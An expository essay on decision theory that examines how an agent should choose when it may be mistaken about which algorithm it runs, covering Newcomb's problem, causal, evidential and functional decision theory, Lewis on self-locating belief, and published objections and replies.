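# Choosing a decision algorithm when an agent may be wrong about its own

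## Choosing an algorithm without being sure which one you run

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a program, should choose given what it believes and wants. The agent's decision algorithm is the procedure that takes it from its information to its choice. An agent can be uncertain or wrong about its own algorithm, but decision theorists usually assume that it knows the algorithm and is uncertain only about things outside itself, such as how dice will land, what a box contains or what other players will do.

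Suppose engineers build a machine to run an algorithm, A1. During a decision, a cosmic ray flips a bit in the processor and sends the program down the wrong branch. For this decision, the machine is running a slightly different algorithm, A2. Its stored description of itself still reads "A1", so A2 is an algorithm with a false belief about itself. Suppose also that ten other machines do run A1. The faulty machine reasons that they will choose whatever it chooses, since they all run the same algorithm. Its plan depends on this link between its choice and theirs, which no longer exists because it is running A2. How should an agent choose if it has to allow for cases like this?

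Error correction makes flipped bits rare, but an agent can be wrong about its own algorithm without any hardware fault. For example, a manager may believe she hires based on test scores when she actually hires people who remind her of herself. If she tries to improve how she hires, she starts from a wrong idea of how she hires now.

### Newcomb's problem and the theories that divide over it

The standard measure of an option is its expected utility. The agent lists the outcomes the option might have, multiplies the value it puts on each outcome (the utility) by the probability of that outcome if it takes the option, and adds up the products:

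EU(a) = Σ P(outcome if a) × U(outcome)

That condition matters, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying changes the probability of passing.

Theorists disagree about how to read that "if". Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability, or how likely the outcome is given the news that I take this option. Causal decision theorists read it as being about what the option would cause. The two readings usually agree, but they can differ because one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't affect the next toss.

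In 1969, Robert Nozick published the case that made the split famous, and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

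| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential agent then values one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and both boxes at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so it takes one. A causal agent reasons that the million is already either there or not. Whatever probability p it gives to the million being there, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and both are worth exactly $1,000 more, so it takes both. If the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of chooser, the evidential agent takes one box at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. A hardware fault in one decision out of a million would not change this choice, but more frequent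 faults combined with closer payoffs might.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. Two players in separate rooms each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, mutual cooperation brings each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection brings each $1,000, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting therefore pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does. If the players know they are psychological twins, an evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is excellent evidence that its twin cooperates too, while a causal agent still defects because its choice can't affect its twin's.

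A causal graph shows where the disagreement lies. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it influences. Air pressure has one arrow to the reading on a barometer and another to the chance of rain. To work out what would happen if somebody pushed the needle to "storm", we cut the arrow into the reading, set the reading to "storm", and follow the arrows out of it. This is called surgery on the graph. No arrow leads from the reading to the rain, so the chance of rain doesn't change. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's physical make-up has one arrow to its act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the box. Causal decision theorists perform the surgery on the act, which cuts the arrow from the make-up to the act and leaves the contents of the box unchanged.

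One can also intervene earlier in the causal graph, by setting the agent's make-up, which changes the act and the prediction together. A more radical idea is to add a node for the output of the abstract computation that the agent carries out, with arrows to everything that depends on that output, including other agents' models of it. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* extended causal graphs along these lines, representing the decision-maker as a computational process. His agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and two such agents cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

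The functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares belongs to the same family. They explain the link between agent and predictor with calculators. Two working calculators will both show 7336 when somebody enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this logical dependence "subjunctive dependence". If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and changing the color of one would not change the color of the other. Their agent therefore asks which output of its own procedure would be best, and treats everything that logically depends on that output as changing with it.

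An agent that considers only what its act will cause can often decide without any opinion about which algorithm it runs, but an agent that reasons "whatever I output, they output" has to be right about what it shares with them, so the flipped bit becomes a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a cosmic ray could change what one calculator shows, but answer that errors weaken the dependence between the outputs without removing it. That seems right for calculators, where an onlooker compares two devices. It is less clear what follows when the error is in the agent doing the reasoning.

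Uncertainty about which algorithm an agent runs also makes it harder to say who is choosing. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a commentary on an essay about these theories, objects to taking "you" to mean one physical copy when the same algorithm may be running in many places. If "you" instead refers to the algorithm wherever it runs, an agent that is wrong about its algorithm is also wrong about which systems count as itself.

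"Choosing an algorithm" is also ambiguous. It can mean settling what one's present algorithm outputs, as Yudkowsky and Soares intend, or picking which algorithm to run. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that picks an algorithm by going through a list of candidate functions, working out how well it would do with each, and imitating the best. But the predictor has modelled the function that does the comparing, which is not on the list. So the agent must imagine the predictor treating it as if it were the candidate, which is the puzzle it hoped to avoid. Causal decision theorists make a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can grant that a person does well to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, and still hold that taking one box is the wrong act when the time comes. An agent that may be mistaken about itself can go wrong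 in either sense, by settling the output of an algorithm it isn't running or by picking an algorithm and failing to adopt it.

### Knowing about an algorithm and knowing that one runs it

A2 may know everything about A1 and still be wrong about which algorithm it runs itself. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) distinguishes knowing facts about the world from knowing who you are in it. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

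Programs can be in the same position as the gods. Two machines stand in a building, one running algorithm A and the other algorithm B. Each has the complete source code of both algorithms, a floor plan, and an accurate list of which rack runs which algorithm. Each can therefore know everything about A and still be unable to conclude "I am running A".

Lewis treats belief as self-ascription, that is, believing of oneself that one has some property. This includes beliefs about the world. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does, which either everybody in a given world has or nobody does. But some inhabitants of a world can run A while others don't, so no belief about what the world is like can replace the belief that one runs A oneself. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015), a chapter in a companion to Lewis's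 work, adds that he needs self-ascription as a basic notion, not as the act of ascribing a property to some individual who turns out to be oneself.

Self-ascriptions can be false. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a madman named Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every way that bears on what he believes, in which case both men believe the same thing but only Hume is right. A2 is like Heimson, and A1 is like Hume. Both machines hold the belief "I am A1" in the same form, so A2 can't discover its error by examining that belief more closely.

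Evidence has to come from somewhere else, and another of Perry's characters shows how it can. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, has read his own biography without recognising himself in it. He can't work out who he is from reading alone, but he can also see what is around him. If he comes to believe from the books that exactly one person is perceiving what he perceives, and that this person is Lingens, he can conclude that he is Lingens. A machine could similarly conclude that it runs A from a log showing that only one processor received this input at this moment and that that processor ran A. The weakness of this method is that the machine has to read the log with the same processor it is unsure about.

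Lewis thought that decision theory could handle uncertainty about who one is with very little change. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible inhabitants of possible worlds, any of whom it might be, instead of to the worlds themselves. Suppose Lingens knows that one amnesiac is lost at Stanford, where the way out is down, that another is lost in the Widener library, where it is up, and that he is one of the two. If he gives probability p to being the one at Stanford, he can choose without any new principle, since going down gets him out with probability p and going up with probability 1 − p.

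An agent's uncertainty about whether it runs A1 or A2 is partly like Lingens's uncertainty about where he is. But Lingens deliberates the same way wherever he is, while for an agent unsure of its algorithm, the possibilities differ in how it deliberates. A1 and A2 might assign different probabilities, or reach different choices from the same probabilities. Giving the agent a formula to follow doesn't help, because it may not be following that formula.

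Not much seems to depend on the word "I" either. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs argues that closely connected agents could use the concept "we" to do the jobs philosophers have given to "I", such as connecting impersonal knowledge to action and reflecting on one's own reasoning. A cluster of machines that thinks "we run A1" would still be wrong if one of them ran A2.

### Three gaps

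An agent's intended algorithm is the one it tries to run, or believes it runs. Its implemented algorithm describes what its physical parts actually compute and do. Discussions of how an agent can fall short of its intended algorithm tend to conflate three gaps: misidentification, approximation and interference after the decision.

In misidentification, the gap that A2 and the hiring manager illustrate, the agent believes it runs one algorithm but actually runs another. It may deliberate smoothly and notice nothing wrong.

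An agent that approximates falls short in a different way, by carrying out only a rough version of the calculation it is meant to do. A shopper who wants the lowest price per gram rounds the numbers in her head. A chess program that is meant to find the best move stops searching when its time runs out. Neither needs a false belief about itself, since the shopper knows that she rounds and the program may have an accurate record of how deep it searches. But they lack the answer that the full calculation would have given. Lewis's framework does not cover this problem, which he openly set aside. It represents beliefs using possible worlds and their inhabitants. The equations 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 are both true in every possible world, so the framework cannot represent someone who knows the first but is unsure of the second. An algorithm's output on a given input is also a mathematical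 fact, so an agent can correctly self-ascribe "I run A" without knowing what A will output. This is a persistent difficulty for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about.

A post-decision process is anything that can come between a decision and the act, spoiling the act without affecting the deliberation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a 2012 example from Brian Hedden in which a hiker, Jane, comes to a fast creek that reaches to mid-thigh. Fording it would be best, and she is able to, but she seriously doubts that she can. She might decide to cross and be carried downstream by the current. Similarly, a dieter may resolve to leave the cake and then eat it through a failure of will, or a robot's controller may correctly output "stop" while a worn relay keeps the motor turning.

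The same physical fault can cause different gaps depending on where it occurs. If a bit flips in the middle of the reasoning, the machine runs A2 instead of A1. If a bit flips in the memory cell that carries the finished decision to the motors, the machine runs A1 correctly but does something other than what A1 decided. This difference matters in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has a perfect copy of A1 and doesn't know about the fault. She may be wrong about the machine's decision in the first case, while in the second she is right about the decision but wrong about the act. If the machine instead approximates by rounding, a predictor who works out the exact answer may mispredict it, but one who copies the rounding won't.

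The gaps can also occur together. An agent that approximates while believing that it calculates exactly has misidentified itself as well.

### Where the question came from

Participants on the online forum LessWrong put the question in this form in 2009, in an exchange about timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky had not yet published the theory, so they relied on what he had said about it in discussion. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the same forum, illustrates the usual starting point. The reader imagines being an AI's decision algorithm, choosing an output with access to its own source code and a record of all its memories and sensory data. But having a copy of the source code in memory doesn't guarantee that the hardware executes it. One participant objected that timeless decision theory could not naturally represent an agent mistaken about which computation it was. Another replied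 that causal graphs already allow for such errors.

That exchange and the philosophical literature on options (the things a decision theory tells an agent to choose among) have produced four views. The first is that the agent may take its algorithm as known and treat faults as ordinary noise. Second, the participant who raised the objection proposed that an agent should consider every algorithm it might be and weigh each by its probability. The third view is that the agent should pick the algorithm that its own errors would harm least. Fourth, some philosophers hold that an agent chooses only its decisions, and that the acts that may or may not follow are not among its options.

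## The view that the agent's algorithm can be taken as known

Every decision theory needs inputs that it doesn't supply. An evidential agent needs probabilities and utilities to compare its options, and a causal agent also needs a causal graph. If a gambler loses money because she had the wrong odds on a horse, nobody blames the formula for expected utility. One can treat an agent's description of its own algorithm as one more input. A false description will make the agent choose badly, but that is a reason to correct the description rather than the rule for choosing.

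Yudkowsky and Soares similarly test their agents only in situations that the agents' models portray accurately. They point out that if an agent is playing chess but its model represents the game as checkers, its losses reveal little about how well it makes decisions. A2, with its stored label "A1", seems to be in much the same position. The approach also suits machines better than people. An engineer who designs a decision-making program has to specify it and can store an accurate copy in the machine's memory, while a hiring manager has no such record of their own algorithm.

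### A formula that refers to itself

An agent that follows the timeless decision theory of Yudkowsky takes the action A for which this sum over outcomes O is highest:

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

U(O) is the utility of the outcome. The box-arrow stands for "if it were the case that … then …", so P is the probability that O would follow if the computation yielded A, given what the agent knows about everything else. "This computation" means the formula itself, including the instruction to take the action with the highest sum, and not the agent's whole brain. Yudkowsky assumed that the agent makes its decisions by evaluating this formula, so the phrase "this computation" includes the assumption that the agent knows its own algorithm.

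The later formula of Yudkowsky and Soares has the same structure:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. V is the value of the outcome and E its expected value. "Do" stands for surgery on the graph, and "argmax" picks the action a that makes the expectation largest. FDT appears on both sides of the equation. On the left it is the answer the agent is working out, and inside the brackets it names a variable that stands for this answer in the agent's model. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the self-reference harmless, because an agent can have a variable for a value it doesn't know yet, just as a pupil can name an unknown before solving for it. The logician Stephen Kleene also proved that programs can contain accurate representations of themselves.

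A causal agent uses nearly the same formula, with its physical act in place of the output. In Newcomb's problem, a functional agent gets the same figures as an evidential one, but their figures differ when a correlation doesn't come from a computation. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking is harmless. An evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has cancer, whereas a functional agent smokes because the cancer doesn't depend on its output.

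In Yudkowsky and Soares's full statement of the smoking lesion problem, the agent is unsure which decision function it is running. Its preferences depend on whether it has the lesion, and it can't tell by introspection whether it does. If it assigns probability p to having the lesion, an agent that does have it calculates that smoking is better by p × $1,000, because the pleasure counts only if the function it is setting is the one that controls its body. A small p shrinks this advantage but can't reverse it. The formula therefore allows the agent some uncertainty about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it, partly because agents ignorant of their own desires seem unrealistic.

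The agent with the lesion sets the right variable without knowing it is the right one, because the formula picks out the variable by the inputs the agent is using. This works only while the hardware evaluates the formula. The machine with the flipped bit may set the variable for A1's output while its body follows A2.

### Program and data

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different problem in 2009. He argued that a person is not uniquely one program, because one can divide any physical object into a program and its data in an astronomical number of ways. At one extreme, everything runs the same program, the laws of physics, and objects differ only in the arrangement of their particles and fields. At the other, every exact physical state is a separate program with no data. Yudkowsky had advised agents to choose as though they controlled the output of the computation they implement. Under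 that advice, someone who sees herself as the laws of physics would choose as though she controlled every object in the universe, while someone who sees herself as one exact physical state would choose as though she controlled only herself.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of a pocket calculator. Someone who doesn't know the answer types in 3 + 3, and a 6 lights up. She may conclude that 3 + 3 = 6, that 3 + 3 is even, that 2 × 3 = 6, or that circuits of this design light up in this pattern. Each description may at first suggest something different about a second, similar calculator, but if she reasons soundly, the conclusions can't contradict each other. An agent can likewise describe itself in several valid ways, and doesn't need to decide which description is the "real" one.

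He then asked for a case where the choice of description would matter. One suggestion was a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that are similar but not identical, where a player might see herself as controlling both moves or only her own. Yudkowsky answered that an onlooker would face the same difficulty. If she knew part of each program's code and learned one program's move, she would still have to work out what it implied about the other's. That seems right, but working this out requires a method of reasoning about logical facts that Yudkowsky didn't have. He called such missing parts "magic" to remind himself that he didn't understand them.

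Wei Dai, who proposed the related updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, suggested taking the division into program and data as given, as decision theorists already do with probabilities, utilities and causal relations. He thought most decision problems come with an obvious division. Causal decision theory needs one too, since a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could in principle identify with both players and choose among all four pairs of moves, though nobody does. One objection was that this kind of answer can end an inquiry early. A theorist could "solve" game theory by telling each player to do whatever is best given its prior beliefs about the opponent. Anyone satisfied with that would never have discovered Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

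Another participant proposed that the program is whatever the agent can fully control and hold constant across the situations in the problem, and that everything else is data. A person who worries about procrastination would then draw the line between program and data inside her own mind. *Notes on Can you control the past* similarly separates a whole person from the small algorithm she uses on a simple problem, since a predictor can run the algorithm without running the person. Both proposals help an agent that knows its weaknesses, because it can count them among its circumstances, but an agent that doesn't know its weaknesses will draw the line in the wrong place.

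Yudkowsky admitted that approximation was an open problem. An agent with limited computing power may only be able to approximate the formula, so its output can differ from the formula's. He didn't know whether "this computation" should then refer to the approximation, or whether the agent should keep reasoning about the exact formula and get as close to it as it can. He had assumed that the agent had enough computing power.

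### Faults as ordinary noise

Hardware faults looked easier to deal with. In the 2009 exchange about mistaken agents, one participant pointed out that every variable in a causal graph already has an error term, which stands for all the influences the graph leaves out. As long as these terms are independent, they don't need to be drawn. A cosmic ray that changes the agent's act is one such influence, so an agent that uses causal graphs has already allowed for it.

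Newcomb's problem provides a test of this view. Suppose the predictor never errs, but a fault flips the agent's act with probability q, so the agent sometimes decides on one box and takes both, or decides on both and takes one. The result depends on whether the predictor predicts the decision or the act.

| | Value of deciding on one box | Value of deciding on both | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
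| Predictor foresees only the decision | $1,000,000 + $1,000q | $1,000 − $1,000q | $999,000 + $2,000q |
| Predictor foresees the act | $1,000,000 − $999,000q | $1,000 + $999,000q | $999,000 × (1 − 2q) |

If the predictor foresees only the decision, deciding on one box is better for every q. The million is in the box whatever the agent's arm does, and a fault just adds the extra $1,000. If she foresees the act, deciding on one box is better as long as q is below 1/2. Above that, the agent's arm does the opposite of what it decides more often than not, so it should decide on both boxes to end up with one. With a fault rate of one in ten, deciding on one box is worth $900,100 and deciding on both is worth $100,900. If the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, the $999,000 in the last column becomes $979,000 and nothing else changes. Twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose moves flip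 independently get the same result as in the second row, so they should decide to cooperate whenever q is below 1/2.

These results support the view that faults need no special treatment, since no realistic machine fails half the time. But the second row violates the independence condition, because a predictor who foresees the act must also foresee the fault. The fault therefore influences both the prediction and the act, and has to appear on the diagram. Including it doesn't change the choice here at ordinary fault rates, but an agent that treats the fault as noise can end up with less money. Suppose that 40 per cent of machines have a relay that always reverses the act, and that a machine doesn't know whether it has one. It should decide on one box, which is worth $600,400 on average. A machine that could inspect its relay and reverse its decision when necessary would get $1,000,000 every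 time.

An agent's faults can also depend on what it chooses. A weak-willed agent may take the extra $1,000 in 70 per cent of the cases in which it has resolved to leave it, but never fail to take both boxes when it planned to. If the predictor foresees the act, deciding on one box is still better, because it gives a 30 per cent chance of the million and deciding on both gives none. More generally, deciding on one box is better whenever the two failure rates add up to less than 1. This rule holds because a failed attempt at one option in Newcomb's problem produces the other. If one kind of failure were a disaster, the agent would have to compare the failures as well as the options, as it would under the view that it should choose the algorithm its own errors would harm least.

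Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which an evidential agent chooses badly because her choice is correlated with a fault. She can take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and anyone hit by a ray has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her, and she would expect to lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. A functional agent evaluates its options by intervening on its own output, which breaks the correlation, so it takes the $100.

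The earlier faults left the reasoning behind the decision intact, but A2's fault is in the reasoning itself. The participant who raised the objection in 2009 thought that such a fault changes which computation takes place, while the other thought that a rare fault the predictor couldn't detect still belonged in the error term. The second view seems correct for someone watching the machine, who only needs to know how often it departs from A1's output. But the error term doesn't help the machine, which is by then reasoning with A2 and may no longer be using the graph properly. The designer can choose A1 with its fault rate in mind, but a machine running A2 can't be relied on to follow that design, which is one reason to want an agent that weighs the algorithms it might be running.

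Participants discussing *Towards a New Decision Theory* considered a human version of the problem. Players each build an AI to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and one player has a brain lesion that makes him play "defect" but doesn't impair his engineering skill. If everyone else builds a cooperator, he takes their money. One participant considered this an absurd result for a theory in which skilled players cooperate. Another replied that the man with the lesion was lucky, and that nobody can copy his luck on purpose because giving oneself such a lesion is a way of deciding to defect. The reply added that when there are many players who care about their own totals, one certain defector wouldn't normally make it worthwhile for the others to defect too. This reply treats the lesion as noise, which is convincing as advice to the other players, but the man with the lesion may believe that he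 is a cooperator like them.

### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He noticed that an agent following functional decision theory is certain that it follows the theory, and stays certain whatever it imagines doing. He could find no argument for this assumption. He asked why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is a self-ascription of the kind Lewis described, and the agent can make it without knowing its algorithm. It would probably be enough for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has studied what kind of agent she faces. It is less useful in the twin case, because an agent can be the kind that cooperates for reasons its twin doesn't share, or because of a fault.

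His suggestion would also avoid a mathematical difficulty. If an algorithm outputs A on some input, then "it outputs B" is a mathematical falsehood, like 2 + 2 = 5, yet the functional agent has to work out what would follow if it were true. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the opaque box contains a round square. He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still obey the laws of probability under such a supposition, because the agent would remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false.

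Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but regard the gap as technical. They note that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may well be true. The comparison helps while the agent is still deliberating and doesn't know its own output. Even then, supposing an output is different from observing one. An agent that sees an exact copy of itself output A can infer that A had the highest expected utility. If it drew the same inference whenever it merely supposed that it would output A, every option would look best as soon as the agent considered it. The agent must therefore avoid that inference while still inferring that its copies will output A. Yudkowsky had noticed this problem and considered ordering logical facts so that surgery on the output would leave the ranking of the options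 unchanged.

In Schwarz's Procreation example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "don't procreate", he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So he has children, and has a much worse life than an agent following causal decision theory would. A reader objected that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned in the same way. Schwarz answered that he meant the match between father and son to be only probable, which removes the contradiction. The son makes himself miserable because he believes he shares an algorithm with his father, and the example works even if that belief is true.

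### MacAskill's objections

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains a starker example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and nobody will ever predict this agent again. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes Left and burns, because if its algorithm's output were "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers this absurd, since the agent knows what each box will bring and picks the worse one.

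Abram Demski defended the choice in a reply to MacAskill's essay. He judges a policy by its average result over all the ways the problem might have gone, as in updateless decision theory. An agent that always takes Left saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. Another reply was that the answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent can take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, and the conflict disappears. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, describes the two sides as at an impasse because neither will give up its intuitions.

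Seeing the bomb also makes it hard to keep treating the algorithm as known. Suppose the agent believes it runs an algorithm that takes Left, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to running one that takes Right. It would see this bomb once in a trillion trillion times if it is correct about itself, and almost every time if it is wrong. After seeing the bomb, it should therefore give odds of about a million trillion to one that it has misidentified its algorithm. The argument for taking Left started from what the agent's algorithm would have made the simulation do, and the agent now has overwhelming evidence that it had the wrong algorithm in mind.

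Some defenders of functional decision theory instead argue that the agent can't tell whether it is the real person or the predictor's simulation. The critic in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) finds this bizarre, because he knows that he is conscious and one can stipulate that the simulation isn't. But even if the defenders are right, the agent is unsure only which copy it is, and still takes for granted which algorithm the copies run.

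MacAskill also observes that predictors rarely need to know anyone's algorithm. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor only asks people where they come from. An agent following functional decision theory would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although the case for taking one seemed not to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. Demski suggested that functional decision theorists could accept this result. MacAskill replies that they would then lose much of the original reason for their theory. He adds that one could turn a simple physical cause into a predictor in tiny steps, and at some point a trivial change would switch the agent from taking two boxes to taking one.

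His deepest objection is that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then flips its sign. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. He argues that there are only two physical processes and a choice about how to interpret them. The problem is worse if, under a strange enough interpretation, some part of the US economy also runs the agent's algorithm, because an agent imagining a different output would then have to imagine a different economy as well.

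Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson handles the calculator example fairly well. Anyone who knows how both calculators are built and sees 7336 on the ordinary one can predict that the foreign one will show −7336, whatever the minus sign means. An agent could likewise use the link between its output and a predictor's behaviour without deciding whether they run "the same" algorithm. The economy example is a weaker objection than it looks, because an interpretation made up after the fact to fit the economy's movements wouldn't help anybody predict them. Another reply to MacAskill was that Bayesians already accept some indeterminacy in the probabilities that define a problem, and can treat what depends on an algorithm's output as similarly subjective. The person who offered it conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

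But the first answer creates a new difficulty. If an agent may use any reliable inference from its own output to other events, it should also use the one about Scots and the English, and functional decision theory starts to look like the evidential theory it was meant to replace. Limiting the agent to inferences that depend on a shared computation requires a way to tell when two physical systems share one, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't have. Their formula takes the graph G as given, and they call working out such dependence from observation perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. An agent that takes its algorithm as known therefore also has to take as known which other systems depend on it.

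## The view that an agent should weigh every algorithm it might be

An agent that doubts which algorithm it runs could treat this doubt like any other uncertainty and average over the possibilities. Psy-Kosh, the forum participant who raised the problem of mistaken agents in 2009, proposed this in a post called *timeless identity crisis*. The post aims to give timeless decision theory a way to account for possible error, not to explain how an agent could find out which algorithm it runs. People can consider the possibility that they have brain damage, and Psy-Kosh thought an agent's decision theory should let it consider similar faults in itself, even if it then dismisses them as too unlikely to matter.

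The standard theory leaves room for such a proposal. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2023) lists what an agent needs besides a decision algorithm, including the ability to identify which parts of its causal graph represent the agent itself. Altair doesn't describe this ability formally, and the decision algorithm receives a graph with the correct node already marked.

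### The selector

Psy-Kosh first pictured an arrow from the abstract algorithm to the agent's physical make-up, or "innards", and another from the innards to the output. But a cosmic ray can alter the output even though it can't alter an abstract algorithm. Psy-Kosh therefore reversed the order and put the innards, meaning the initial state of the hardware and software, first. They have an arrow to a "selector", the physical process that determines which abstract algorithm's output becomes the agent's output. Cosmic rays and other outside disturbances also have arrows to the selector. A ray switches the machine from algorithm A1 to algorithm A2 without changing A1.

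The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of the agent's internal workings, and this model has its own selector, which is subject to its own disturbances. If a ray hits the agent while deliberating, the agent may run A2 while the predictor's model correctly runs A1.

To choose, the agent lists the algorithms it might be running. It takes one possible act and supposes that the first algorithm on the list outputs it. It performs surgery on that output and works out the expected result, then does the same for the other algorithms. It multiplies each result by the probability that it runs the algorithm in question and adds up the products. After repeating this for every act, it takes the one with the highest total:

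V(a) = Σ P(I run Aᵢ) × E[U | do(Aᵢ outputs a)]

The sum runs over the candidate algorithms A₁, A₂, .... If one candidate has probability 1, the formula reduces to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, which has a single variable for the agent's own output. For each act, the agent adds up the results across algorithms, as Psy-Kosh clarifies in a later note in the post. The first wording could be read to mean that the agent finds the best act for A₁ and A₂ separately, which might give it two different recommendations.

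Psy-Kosh acknowledged ignoring whether an agent could compute all this. A million-bit program has a million variants that differ from it by a single bit, so a real agent would have to group its candidate algorithms into a few broad classes.

Researchers who study cause and effect already use something like the selector. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (2013) describe a man called Bob whose attendance at parties depends on Ann's. They give him a hidden variable with four values, one for each function he might follow: always stay at home, always go, go exactly when she goes, or go exactly when she doesn't. Bob goes to 90 per cent of the parties Ann attends and stays away from 90 per cent of the ones she misses. If neither of them is at tonight's party, the probability that he would have come if she had depends on why he sometimes misses her parties. If the only reason is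 that he is sometimes ill or busy, the probability is 90 per cent. If the only reason is that he is sometimes angry with her and does the opposite of what she does, it is 100 per cent, because their shared absence tonight shows that he isn't angry. Bob's error rate is the same in both cases, so one needs to know not only how often he departs from his usual function but also which function he follows instead.

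### Two groups of a thousand

Psy-Kosh used a similar point against a participant called SilasBarta, who had argued that the independent error terms in a causal graph already cover hardware faults. If a thousand other systems run or model A1, and another thousand run or model A2, then an agent running A1 is linked to the first group and an agent running A2 is linked to the second. Psy-Kosh objected that error terms would only weaken the agent's links, and would not show that an agent that has lost its link to the first group has gained one to the second.

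One reader asked for a concrete version, with a box to pick or a bet to take. Suppose that the agent and all 2,000 systems can each press a button, and that the agent gains one point for every system that presses. It gives probability p to running A1 and 1 − p to running A2. The group it has no link to will do the same thing whatever the agent chooses, so that group adds the same amount to both options and the agent can ignore it. Pressing is then worth

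1000p + 1000(1 − p) = 1000

points more than not pressing. The agent's doubt about itself drops out, because it brings a thousand systems with it either way. An agent that relied on error terms would believe that it had a link to the first group with probability p and no link to the second, so it would value pressing at only 1000p. With p at 0.8 and a charge of 900 points for pressing, it would turn down a bet that is worth 100 points to it.

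SilasBarta replied that an ordinary causal graph could handle this example as well. Another reader agreed with Psy-Kosh that SilasBarta's graph did not handle it, because the graph represented what the predictor knows about the agent's faults, and the example depends on what the agent knows about them. But the same reader asked why an agent would need more than its usual way of handling uncertainty about other systems. It may not, since the selector is an ordinary uncertain variable, and Psy-Kosh's complaint was that people who drew these graphs usually left it out.

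The agent's doubt matters more when the two groups have different effects. Suppose it still gains one point for each A1 system that presses, but loses three for each A2 system that does. Pressing is now worth

1000p − 3000(1 − p) = 4000p − 3000

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. An agent that is 90 per cent sure it runs A1 should press and expect to gain 600 points. An agent that is 60 per cent sure should not, because it would expect to lose 600. If it took its algorithm as known, it would press in both cases and expect to gain 1,000.

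More generally, if pressing gains b points when the agent runs A1 and loses c points when it runs A2, it should press only if p is above c / (b + c). With a fault rate of one in a million, the possible loss has to be about a million times the possible gain before the fault changes the choice, so rare hardware faults will seldom matter. If the agent seriously doubts which algorithm it runs, a much smaller ratio of loss to gain can change its choice.

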